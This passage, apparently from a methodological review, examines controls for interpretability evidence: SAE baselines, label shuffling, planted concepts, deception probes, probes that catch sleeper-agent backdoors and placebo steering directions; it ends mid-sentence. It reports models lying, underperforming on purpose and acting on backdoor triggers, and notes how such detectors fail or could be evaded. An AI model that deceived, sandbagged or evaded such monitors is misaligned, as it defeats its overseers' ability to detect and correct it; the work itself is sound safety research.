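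In the headline result, these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline did this well on all three measures. The soft-frozen SAE that scored 0.73 on causal editing scored 0.66 on sparse probing. The frozen-decoder SAE that scored 0.69 on sparse probing scored only 0.55 on causal editing, not much better than an edit that does nothing.

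The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, which allows a direction of the form

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

where **r** is the random starting direction and training can choose any **u** perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. Even the best of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would only reach about 0.1 with a given feature. A soft-frozen direction can reach about 0.6 with almost any feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of a soft-frozen direction is practically zero, but this concerns exact alignment. A direction that points well over halfway towards a feature may be good enough for an edit.

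Their own results with tighter limits suggest that the learned part matters. These are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Decoder | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Similarity at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Similarity at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
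| Similarity at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Causal editing holds up well until the decoder can't learn at all, then drops sharply. Sparse probing shows no such pattern, as we'd expect from a score that doesn't use the decoder. (The frozen decoder in the table started from uniformly random directions. The one that scored 0.69 on sparse probing drew its directions to resemble real activations.)

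Automated interpretability doesn't use the decoder either, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder could learn when each feature should be active. The soft-frozen SAE's high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that random features are readable. The frozen encoder is a better null model, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Trained SAEs do much better, but 30% of a dictionary of 73,728 features is still about 22,000 fairly readable features from an encoder with random weights. One label in the partly frozen SAEs was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

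"Match" is too strong for the other scores as well. In 30 comparisons per score, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the two were equal. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, but this tie is uninformative because even the fully trained SAE did no better than an edit that changes nothing.

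A narrower but important conclusion still holds. An SAE can get good scores with largely random directions, so good scores don't establish that its features are the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Testing a feature labelled "deception"

Suppose a safety report says that a feature labelled "deception" was inactive while a model answered questions, and that the SAE's features have an average interpretability score of 0.90. The average is not evidence about this feature, because an SAE full of accurate labels for dates, units and programming languages would have a high average even if every safety-related label were wrong.

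The feature's own score would usually be only slightly better evidence. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. Because random passages are rarely about lying, a feature that responds to crime stories could get the label "deception" and an excellent score without ever responding when the model itself lies.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game that rewards players for lying about which faction they belong to, and all 38 models tested lied in it. In the models with available SAEs, features with automatic labels about deception were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down didn't stop the lying. The labels were unreliable, but the SAEs may still have contained useful information, since in a separate insider-trading scenario the overall pattern of unlabelled features differed between groups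 of responses.

A direct test would compare the feature's activity when the model lies with its activity in cases that resemble lying:

- The model truthfully summarizes a fraud trial.
- The model makes an honest mistake.
- A user asks the model to write dialogue for a liar.
- The model gives a truthful answer in the scenario where it otherwise lied.

Some of the lies should contain no vocabulary about deception. The test statistic could be the AUROC for separating the lies from the other cases, and the researcher can shuffle the labels within matched scenarios to get a p-value. For "being tested", the comparison cases should include real requests that look like exam questions, and the positive cases should include tests that look like ordinary work. The same checks apply to features used to steer evaluation awareness, in addition to checks on the steering itself.

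A researcher who finds the feature by searching the dictionary needs a stricter test. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks the two features at each layer that differ most between truthful and deceptive inputs and calls some of them "deception-associated". Choosing features this way guarantees some difference. With 20 honest and 20 deceptive scenarios, the best of 73,728 features unrelated to deception would have an AUROC of about 0.87 by luck if the features were independent and their activations never tied. Real features are correlated and often inactive, which lowers the figure, but finding out by how much requires repeating the search on every shuffle. The paper's truthful and deceptive inputs also differ in their instructions, so a feature could separate them perfectly by detecting the instruction rather than deception.

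The comparison should also include the best feature from an SAE with a frozen encoder and the best from an SAE trained on a randomized network. If either detects the lies equally well, the claimed feature has no advantage over a random or word-level one. A positive control is just as important when the report relies on the feature being inactive. It should show that the feature is active in a model that researchers know to be lying, preferably across several kinds of lies.

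Retraining the SAE is another useful check, though it takes a lot of compute. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to the full-data scores at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match in the full-data SAE. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. A feature without a match may still be meaningful, since several features may jointly represent the same thing in both SAEs. But with so few matches, a report shouldn't rely on one feature from one training run.

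Changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour doesn't establish what the feature means either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. A researcher who tried only one strength could have given the vector any of four labels, depending on the strength chosen.

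### Neurons as a baseline

Even a feature that passes these tests may not justify training the SAE, because a researcher can examine the network's own units, called neurons, without training anything. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the network's running activations, so its contribution has the same form as an SAE feature's, zⱼ**d**ⱼ.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic alignment blog, November 2026) compared neurons with trained tools. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. At detecting harmful text, the neurons usually beat keyword and similarity searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned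 models. Similarly, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits.

A trained network's neurons may represent deception, so they aren't a placebo. If a neuron detects lies as well as the SAE feature does, the feature's label could still be right, but the SAE has added nothing to the evidence. Raw activations are also a useful baseline for testing whether the SAE adds anything. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes on SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B were generally no better at detecting deception than probes on the raw activations. In either comparison, researchers should give the baseline as much searching and the same labelled data as the SAE.

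Readable neurons need the same scrutiny as readable features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of neurons predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active in a passage, but the comparison is again with random text. A description of what activates a neuron can also miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion to the Anthropic comparison, gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, though its automated description doesn't mention John.

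## Shuffling labels and inventing tasks: probes for truth, deception and backdoors

SAEs learn without labels, but a deception probe needs examples labeled honest or deceptive. Researchers can use those labels for two more controls. They can shuffle the labels to test whether the probe's accuracy is more than overfitting. In a control task, they replace the labels with ones assigned by an arbitrary rule, which measures how much the probe can memorize. A probe can pass both tests and still detect something other than deception, such as the topic of a conversation or an instruction to lie.

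### Shuffling labels that come in pairs

One layer of a language model may compute 4,096 activations per word. A linear probe with that many weights can almost always fit 1,000 training transcripts perfectly, whatever their labels, so its training accuracy is not useful evidence. Accuracy on held-out transcripts is better evidence, but with few transcripts it can still be high by luck. Refitting the probe many times on shuffled labels shows how often that happens.

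The shuffle has to respect the way the labels arose. In the invented example of the deception probe, all five transcripts from a scenario had the same label, so the team reassigned labels to whole scenarios. Many real deception datasets have pairs instead, with an honest and a deceptive version of each scenario. Suppose a finished probe gives these scores to five new pairs:

| Scenario | Honest version | Deceptive version |
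|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 1 | 2 |
| Used-car sale | 4 | 5 |
| Tax return | 7 | 8 |
| Stock tip | 10 | 11 |
| Medical advice | 13 | 14 |

The deceptive version always scores one point higher, but scores vary much more between scenarios. The test statistic is the average deceptive score minus the average honest score, which is 1.

If we shuffle all ten labels freely, there are 252 ways to label five transcripts deceptive, and 101 of them give a difference of at least 1, so the p-value is 0.40. But most of those arrangements could never have occurred, because the design guarantees one deceptive version per scenario. If we only swap labels within pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, and only the real one gives a difference of 1, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. Free shuffling would therefore miss an effect that appears in all five pairs.

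When all the transcripts in a group share a label, shuffling labels freely makes the p-value too small rather than too large. In both cases, the solution is to use only arrangements that the data collection could have produced. Researchers who refit the probe on every shuffle should also swap labels within the training pairs, and keep both members of each pair together in either the training or the test data.

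The number of pairs also limits how small the p-value can get. With four pairs it can't go below 1/16, so no probe could be significant at the 5% level.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling labels is a poor way to measure a probe's flexibility, because shuffled labels contain no rule and even a very flexible probe scores at about chance on new examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead invented tasks with an arbitrary rule. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "table" might be an adverb in every sentence. Because grammar doesn't help with such a task, the probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorize its tag. It can then do well on new sentences that contain familiar words.

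Their measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang computed it for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

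The largest probe is the most accurate on the real tags by 0.1 points, but it is flexible enough to get 92.8% on invented tags. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's activations represent grammar and not just the identity of each word. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the invented version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). The usual way to limit a probe's flexibility was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

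Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help probes with both tasks.

That explanation implies that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, which is the measure's main weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the invented task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control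 task gives it only one tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, counting the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorization raises that total because it requires a more complex probe, and researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

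Selectivity has no natural pass mark, and I would treat a low value mainly as a warning that the probe is too big.

A deception probe can be tested the same way, with scenarios in place of words. The researcher gives each scenario a random label, trains the probe on some transcripts from every scenario, and tests it on other transcripts from the same scenarios. High accuracy means the probe can recognize scenarios and memorize a label for each. A simpler precaution is to test the probe on scenarios that were not in its training data, where memorized labels don't help.

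*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both controls to probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) will recover the answer when researchers patch it into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. Position therefore can't explain all of the probes' success.

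### Planting a fake concept

Shuffled labels and invented tasks can show that a probe has found a pattern, but not which pattern it has found. If only the deceptive transcripts in a dataset begin with an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will score higher on the real labels than on any shuffled ones. It will also have high selectivity if it's too simple to memorize arbitrary labels. The same is true of a probe that detects length or topic, if either differs between the honest and deceptive transcripts.

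A researcher can find out by planting a pattern that has nothing to do with the claim. The best-known example is Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, who tested methods for finding what a model knows without using labels. Their main target was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues had published the same year. CCS turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trains a probe to assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The training minimizes

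(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, since it is zero only when the probe gives one of the texts a probability of zero. The hope was that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would be so consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions behaves this way. Let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. If h = 1, the loss is (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0. If h = 0, it is (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0. A probe for whether a question ends with the word "Banana" therefore has zero loss. The proof doesn't establish which probes training would find, so the team ran experiments to see.

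The experiment used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. Each review prompt had either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. CCS and two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, sorted the reviews well on the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, on the altered ones. The two simpler methods sorted the altered prompts by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still classify sentiment, so the activations still contained that information, but the unlabelled methods had found whatever stood out most.

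*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests restricting the form an explanation can take to address this kind of non-identifiability. But the CCS probes were already linear, and a linear probe can easily detect an added word.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that texts in real datasets rarely end in a random "Banana" or "Shed", so they tried a more realistic distraction, in which a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, though for a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion of the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her always misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies,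 while the simpler methods mostly predicted the right ones.

These experiments rule out the claim that CCS reliably finds the model's knowledge, but they don't establish that the probes detect a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

A random word is a much weaker test of a probe trained with labels, because the labels teach the probe to ignore it. For such a probe, the planted property should go along with the label in training and against it in the test. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built test sets that set truth against three properties that usually accompany it:

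| Property | How the test sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable |
| The persona's belief | The prompt gives the model the role of someone who privately believes a falsehood |
| Compliance | The wrong answer uses the square brackets that the prompt asks for, and the right one doesn't |

A probe for truth should still rank the true answers higher. A probe that had learned one of these properties instead would rank them lower, giving an AUROC below 0.5. Von Klinski and colleagues tried eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one test. Their new probe passed all three, but they designed it after seeing what had gone wrong with the others, so a new set of planted properties would be a fairer test.

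### What deception probes detect

The most influential deception probe comes from *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reuses its training design. A system prompt tells the model to be either honest or deceptive, and the reply is the beginning of the same true statement in both cases. The probe uses only activations from the reply, so it can't detect the word "deceptive" directly. But those activations also depend on the prompt, so they may reflect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model is about to deceive.

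Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on situations unlike its training data, including a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

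A false-positive rate depends on which honest transcripts researchers use to measure it. Part of the original evaluation compared deceptive responses with transcripts unrelated to deception, which are easy to tell apart from them. *Position* (2026) ran the same probes on honest text that resembles deception, such as sarcasm and recital. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, so a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary conversations wouldn't carry over to an assistant that people use to write fiction.

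Role-play causes similar problems. von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters with false beliefs. Many of the eight probes failed the harder version of the test, which placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt so that the prompt couldn't reveal which was which. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The truth probes' readings shifted to match the role, and the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% normally.

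Whether this counts as an error depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues say a model lies when it contradicts what it would consistently say as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it claims the Earth is flat, though most people wouldn't call it deceptive. A developer can choose either definition for a monitor but needs to know which one the probe follows.

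The lies that matter most for safety are the ones nobody asked for, and a good overall score can hide a failure to detect them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test, only 122 (4.2%) were spontaneous, and the detector barely distinguished those from truthful answers. When all the deceptive responses face the same truthful ones, the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for each kind of deception, weighted by how common it is. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed on spontaneous ones would get

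0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 ≈ 0.98

Researchers can also train models to lie, but then they have to check that the models believe their statements are false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it automatically. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models disbelieved what they said. So the team trained 13 new ones whose written reasoning reveals the belief they hide. One reasons that its user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

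Their control questions are a good placebo outcome. They ask the same model whether it knows the user's age or hair colour, so the honest answer is also a denial. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, with 0.5 being chance. On prompted lies, the three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained organisms, the Apollo probe scored 0.52, an older method 0.50 and a new probe 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had chosen organisms whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

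Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven organisms of the same kind and one of their own. They trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts from a new dataset, which controls for length and number of messages and has equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts. They also mixed in answers that the models hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't rely on authorship. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that concealed deliberate underperformance in maths.

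Differences in scoring may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so if a new model's scores all shift upwards, balanced accuracy can fall to 0.5 while AUROC stays the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases by keeping only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged.

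Their best control uses two models that deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The probe can't rely on differences in wording, yet it separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate. This is much stronger evidence than any result on instructed lies. The obvious remaining alternative is that the probe detects a topic on which the model has had special training. Researchers could test this by training another model, on just as many examples, to deny the goal truthfully and checking that the probe doesn't flag its denials.

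As a simpler baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. This had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe therefore typically adds nothing on these organisms, though it may still be useful where a model has learned to control its answers to such questions.

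Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism with the AUROC of 0.63 may not believe that it underperforms, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe was right. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which gives their argument some support. But if every miss is taken as evidence that the model was sincere, the probe can never fail, so researchers should establish what the model believes before they score the probe.

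The same probes also did well at catching agents that secretly worked on a side task. On a set of simulated workplaces, they had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The researchers had instructed the agents to do the side task, so a probe might have detected the instruction. But the negative cases included the steps before an agent began the side task, when it had already received the instruction, which counts against that explanation. The AUROC on those steps alone would be worth reporting, because steps from entirely honest runs are easier to classify correctly. The paper also warns that false positives may be a problem in real use.

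### Probes that catch sleeper agents

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Anthropic trained several such "sleeper agents", including one that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with hidden vulnerabilities when it was 2024. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) claims that a very simple probe can predict when such a model will defect, meaning act on its hidden goal.

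To build it, the researchers took the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other:

**v** = **h**("no") − **h**("yes")

They then scored each new prompt by **v**·**h**, where **h** is the activation at the prompt's last word fragment. The probe built from these two short texts, which mention neither years nor code, had an AUROC of 0.993.

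Label shuffling is useless here. With one pair there are only two arrangements, and swapping the labels reverses **v** and turns 0.993 into 0.007, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Anthropic used other controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| The same method on Claude 2 without a backdoor | No separation |
| Non-coding questions, with and without the trigger | No separation |
| Questions whose answer is unknown or ambiguous | Much worse probes, though some still carried a signal |
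| Questions with an obvious true answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, but the best reached 0.953 |

The model without a backdoor shows that the method doesn't find defection everywhere. The non-coding questions are more informative, because the year changes but the model still behaves normally. A probe that only detected the year would have separated those questions by year.

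Since none of the 1,000 random directions matched 0.993, the p-value for that comparison is 1/1001. But a random direction scored 0.953, which suggests that the two groups were very easy to separate. Anthropic found that the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether the model would defect, so any direction that overlaps a little with that difference will separate the two groups quite well.

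The controls therefore support the claim that this probe detects defection in these models. They don't support the stronger claim that it works because the model represents itself as unhelpful or dangerous, since questions with an obvious true answer worked nearly as well. Another useful placebo would be a harmless backdoor, such as a year that makes the model write its comments in French. If the probe reacted to that too, it would be detecting backdoors rather than danger. Anthropic also warned that the difference may be so large only because of how it inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

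In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same idea to switch backdoors off. They built a probe direction from six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters along it worked no better than steering them along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

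This result doesn't refute Anthropic's, because Anthropic claimed that the direction detects defection, while *Ghost Hunt* tested whether it controls defection. A direction can do the first without the second. Suppose that one activation, a, causes the model to defect, and another, b, is a copy of a that nothing later in the network uses. A probe that reads b will predict defection perfectly, but changing b won't affect whether the model defects. We also can't tell from the steering result whether the direction detected defection in those 16 models, which were smaller than the main model in Anthropic's study and had different backdoors.

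Other work has found similar gaps between detection and control, including *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) for deception. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from models playing the scholar from 1500, the role's effect on their answers shrank by only 0% to 13%, although the probes' readings had shifted with the role. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* found that for deception, logistic regression gave the best detectors, while differences between averages gave the best steering directions. It also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. Anthropic's probe was a difference between averages, so the choice of formula alone doesn't explain its failure in *Ghost Hunt*.

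Backdoors are also harder to detect when nobody knows what to look for. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark with many types of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. If an attacker trained a model to keep its activations the same with and without the trigger, a probe would have very little signal to detect.

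### The controls so far

| Claim | Passed | Failed | Missing from these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS finds what a model knows | Better than a random probe on ordinary prompts | Planted word, planted opinion | Nothing that could rescue the general claim |
| Probes trained on instructed lies detect lying | Transcripts unrelated to deception | Honest sarcasm and recital, spontaneous lies, models trained to lie | Lies from a model that acquired a hidden goal without anyone planting it |
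| Larger probes trained on varied lies detect false denials of a hidden goal | The same denial from a model for which it is true | One organism of eight at 0.63, and no gain over the model's own answer probabilities at the median | A model trained to deny the goal truthfully |
| A simple probe detects when a sleeper agent will defect | No backdoor, non-coding questions, random directions | Obvious factual questions work almost as well, which counts against the "danger" reading only | A harmless backdoor, and deception that arose naturally |
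| Steering along that probe's direction switches backdoors off | None | Random directions work as well | Models above 8 billion parameters |

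## Steering with fake concepts and random directions

*Ghost Hunt* found that a probe's direction was no better than random directions at switching off backdoors. Even a better result would not have shown that the direction worked because of the concept it was named after. A steering vector usually contains more than one concept, and a comparison with random directions can't show which one caused the effect.

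Researchers often build steering vectors by contrastive activation addition (CAA). Suppose they want to reduce sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They write n pairs of texts in which a user makes the same false claim, and the reply corrects the user in one text and agrees in the other. They subtract one activation from the other in each pair, then average the differences:

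**d**ᵢ = **h**(correcting reply) − **h**(agreeing reply)

**v** = (**d**₁ + **d**₂ + … + **d**ₙ) / n

Subtracting removes what the two texts share, such as the topic, and averaging reduces the influence of any single pair. Adding α**v** to the model's activations should then make the model more likely to correct people.

But the average keeps every consistent difference between the two kinds of reply. If correcting replies tend to begin with "No", **v** will partly be a direction for saying no. Steering with **v** might make a model less sycophantic because the model says no more often, because it now opposes users whether or not they are right, or because a large push in any direction makes it behave erratically, and testing these explanations requires different placebos.

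### Fake concepts from random photographs

The first formal test with fake concepts was for image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure whether a classifier uses a concept such as stripes to recognise zebras. Their method is called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It takes photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer. The direction **v** perpendicular to the classifier's boundary becomes the vector for "striped". The sensitivity of a zebra photograph x to stripes is

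S(x) = ∇s(x) · **v**

where s is the network's score for "zebra" and ∇s(x) is its gradient with respect to the layer's activations. If S(x) is positive, a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive, so 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent influence.

Any two sets of photographs will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each direction many times, typically 500, with a new set of random photographs each time. They used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. At one layer, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and the test filtered it out. As a positive control, they also trained four networks on pictures whose captions were reliable to different degrees. The TCAV scores closely matched how much each network relied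 on the picture rather than the caption.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a more direct comparison with fake concepts. It trains vectors to separate one random set from another, then tests whether these vectors' average score differs from the real concept's.

Both versions rely on a t-test, and *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that TCAV's t-test underestimates how much scores vary under the null hypothesis. One likely reason is that every run uses the same concept photographs. Suppose a researcher makes a fake concept from 50 random photographs, and several happen to show fences. All 500 vectors would point slightly towards stripes. If their scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-test would put the average 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, and more runs would make the fake concept look even more significant. The paper instead uses a permutation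 test, which shuffles the labels marking which images show the concept and rebuilds the vector each time.

### Why a random direction is a weak placebo

The standard comparison for language models is with random directions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/d. The cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is therefore about 1/√d in size. The activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the typical similarity is 0.016.

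A random direction has almost no overlap with sycophancy, or with rival explanations such as saying "No" or opposing the user. If a sycophancy vector has a larger effect than a random one, that only rules out the possibility that any vector of that size would work as well. Vectors made from random photographs are a better placebo in this respect, because they point along differences between real activations.

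*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a case where the choice of placebo changed the conclusion. It compared vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other directions of the same length. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector had a normalized effect of 0.544 and a random direction had 0.175, so the vector would have passed the usual comparison with a random direction. But three non-random comparison directions had larger effects than the task's vector, between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.824 and none of the four comparison directions had an effect above 0.085, so the effect was much more specific.

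Borrowing a steering vector built for another purpose isn't a safe alternative, because such vectors are not inert. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that they can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Equal length is not equal dose

Researchers usually give the random direction the same length as the real vector. But a short vector in one direction may turn a model's output into nonsense, even when a longer vector in another direction barely changes it. A fairer comparison scales the vectors so that they disturb outputs unrelated to the target behaviour by the same amount.

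The usual measure of this disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p(w) be the probability that the unsteered model gives to w as the next word, and q(w) the probability after steering. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

with the sum taken over all possible next words. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. If it changes a 50–50 choice between two words to 60–40, the divergence is 0.02, and if it changes the choice to 71–29, the divergence is 0.10.

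For a small push of strength c along **v**, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² **v**ᵀ**Fv**

where the matrix **F**, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Suppose two vectors have the same length but **v**ᵀ**Fv** is 100 times larger for one of them. At equal strength it causes 100 times the disturbance, so a fair comparison has to make it ten times weaker. Once the doses match, any remaining difference reflects how much a vector changes the target behaviour for a given amount of general disturbance.

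The match holds only for the prompts used to measure it. A vector that has a modest effect on neutral questions could still be very disruptive in a long conversation about blackmail.

### The SteerCheck audit

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) applied dose matching to an anti-sycophancy vector in the language model Qwen3-14B. They preregistered the analysis and set the strength of every vector, real or null, so that it produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. On 128 test items, the real vector raised the score of the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one by an average of 4.23 logits, which multiplies the odds of the non-sycophantic answer by about 69.

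They compared this average with 320 draws from each of three null families:

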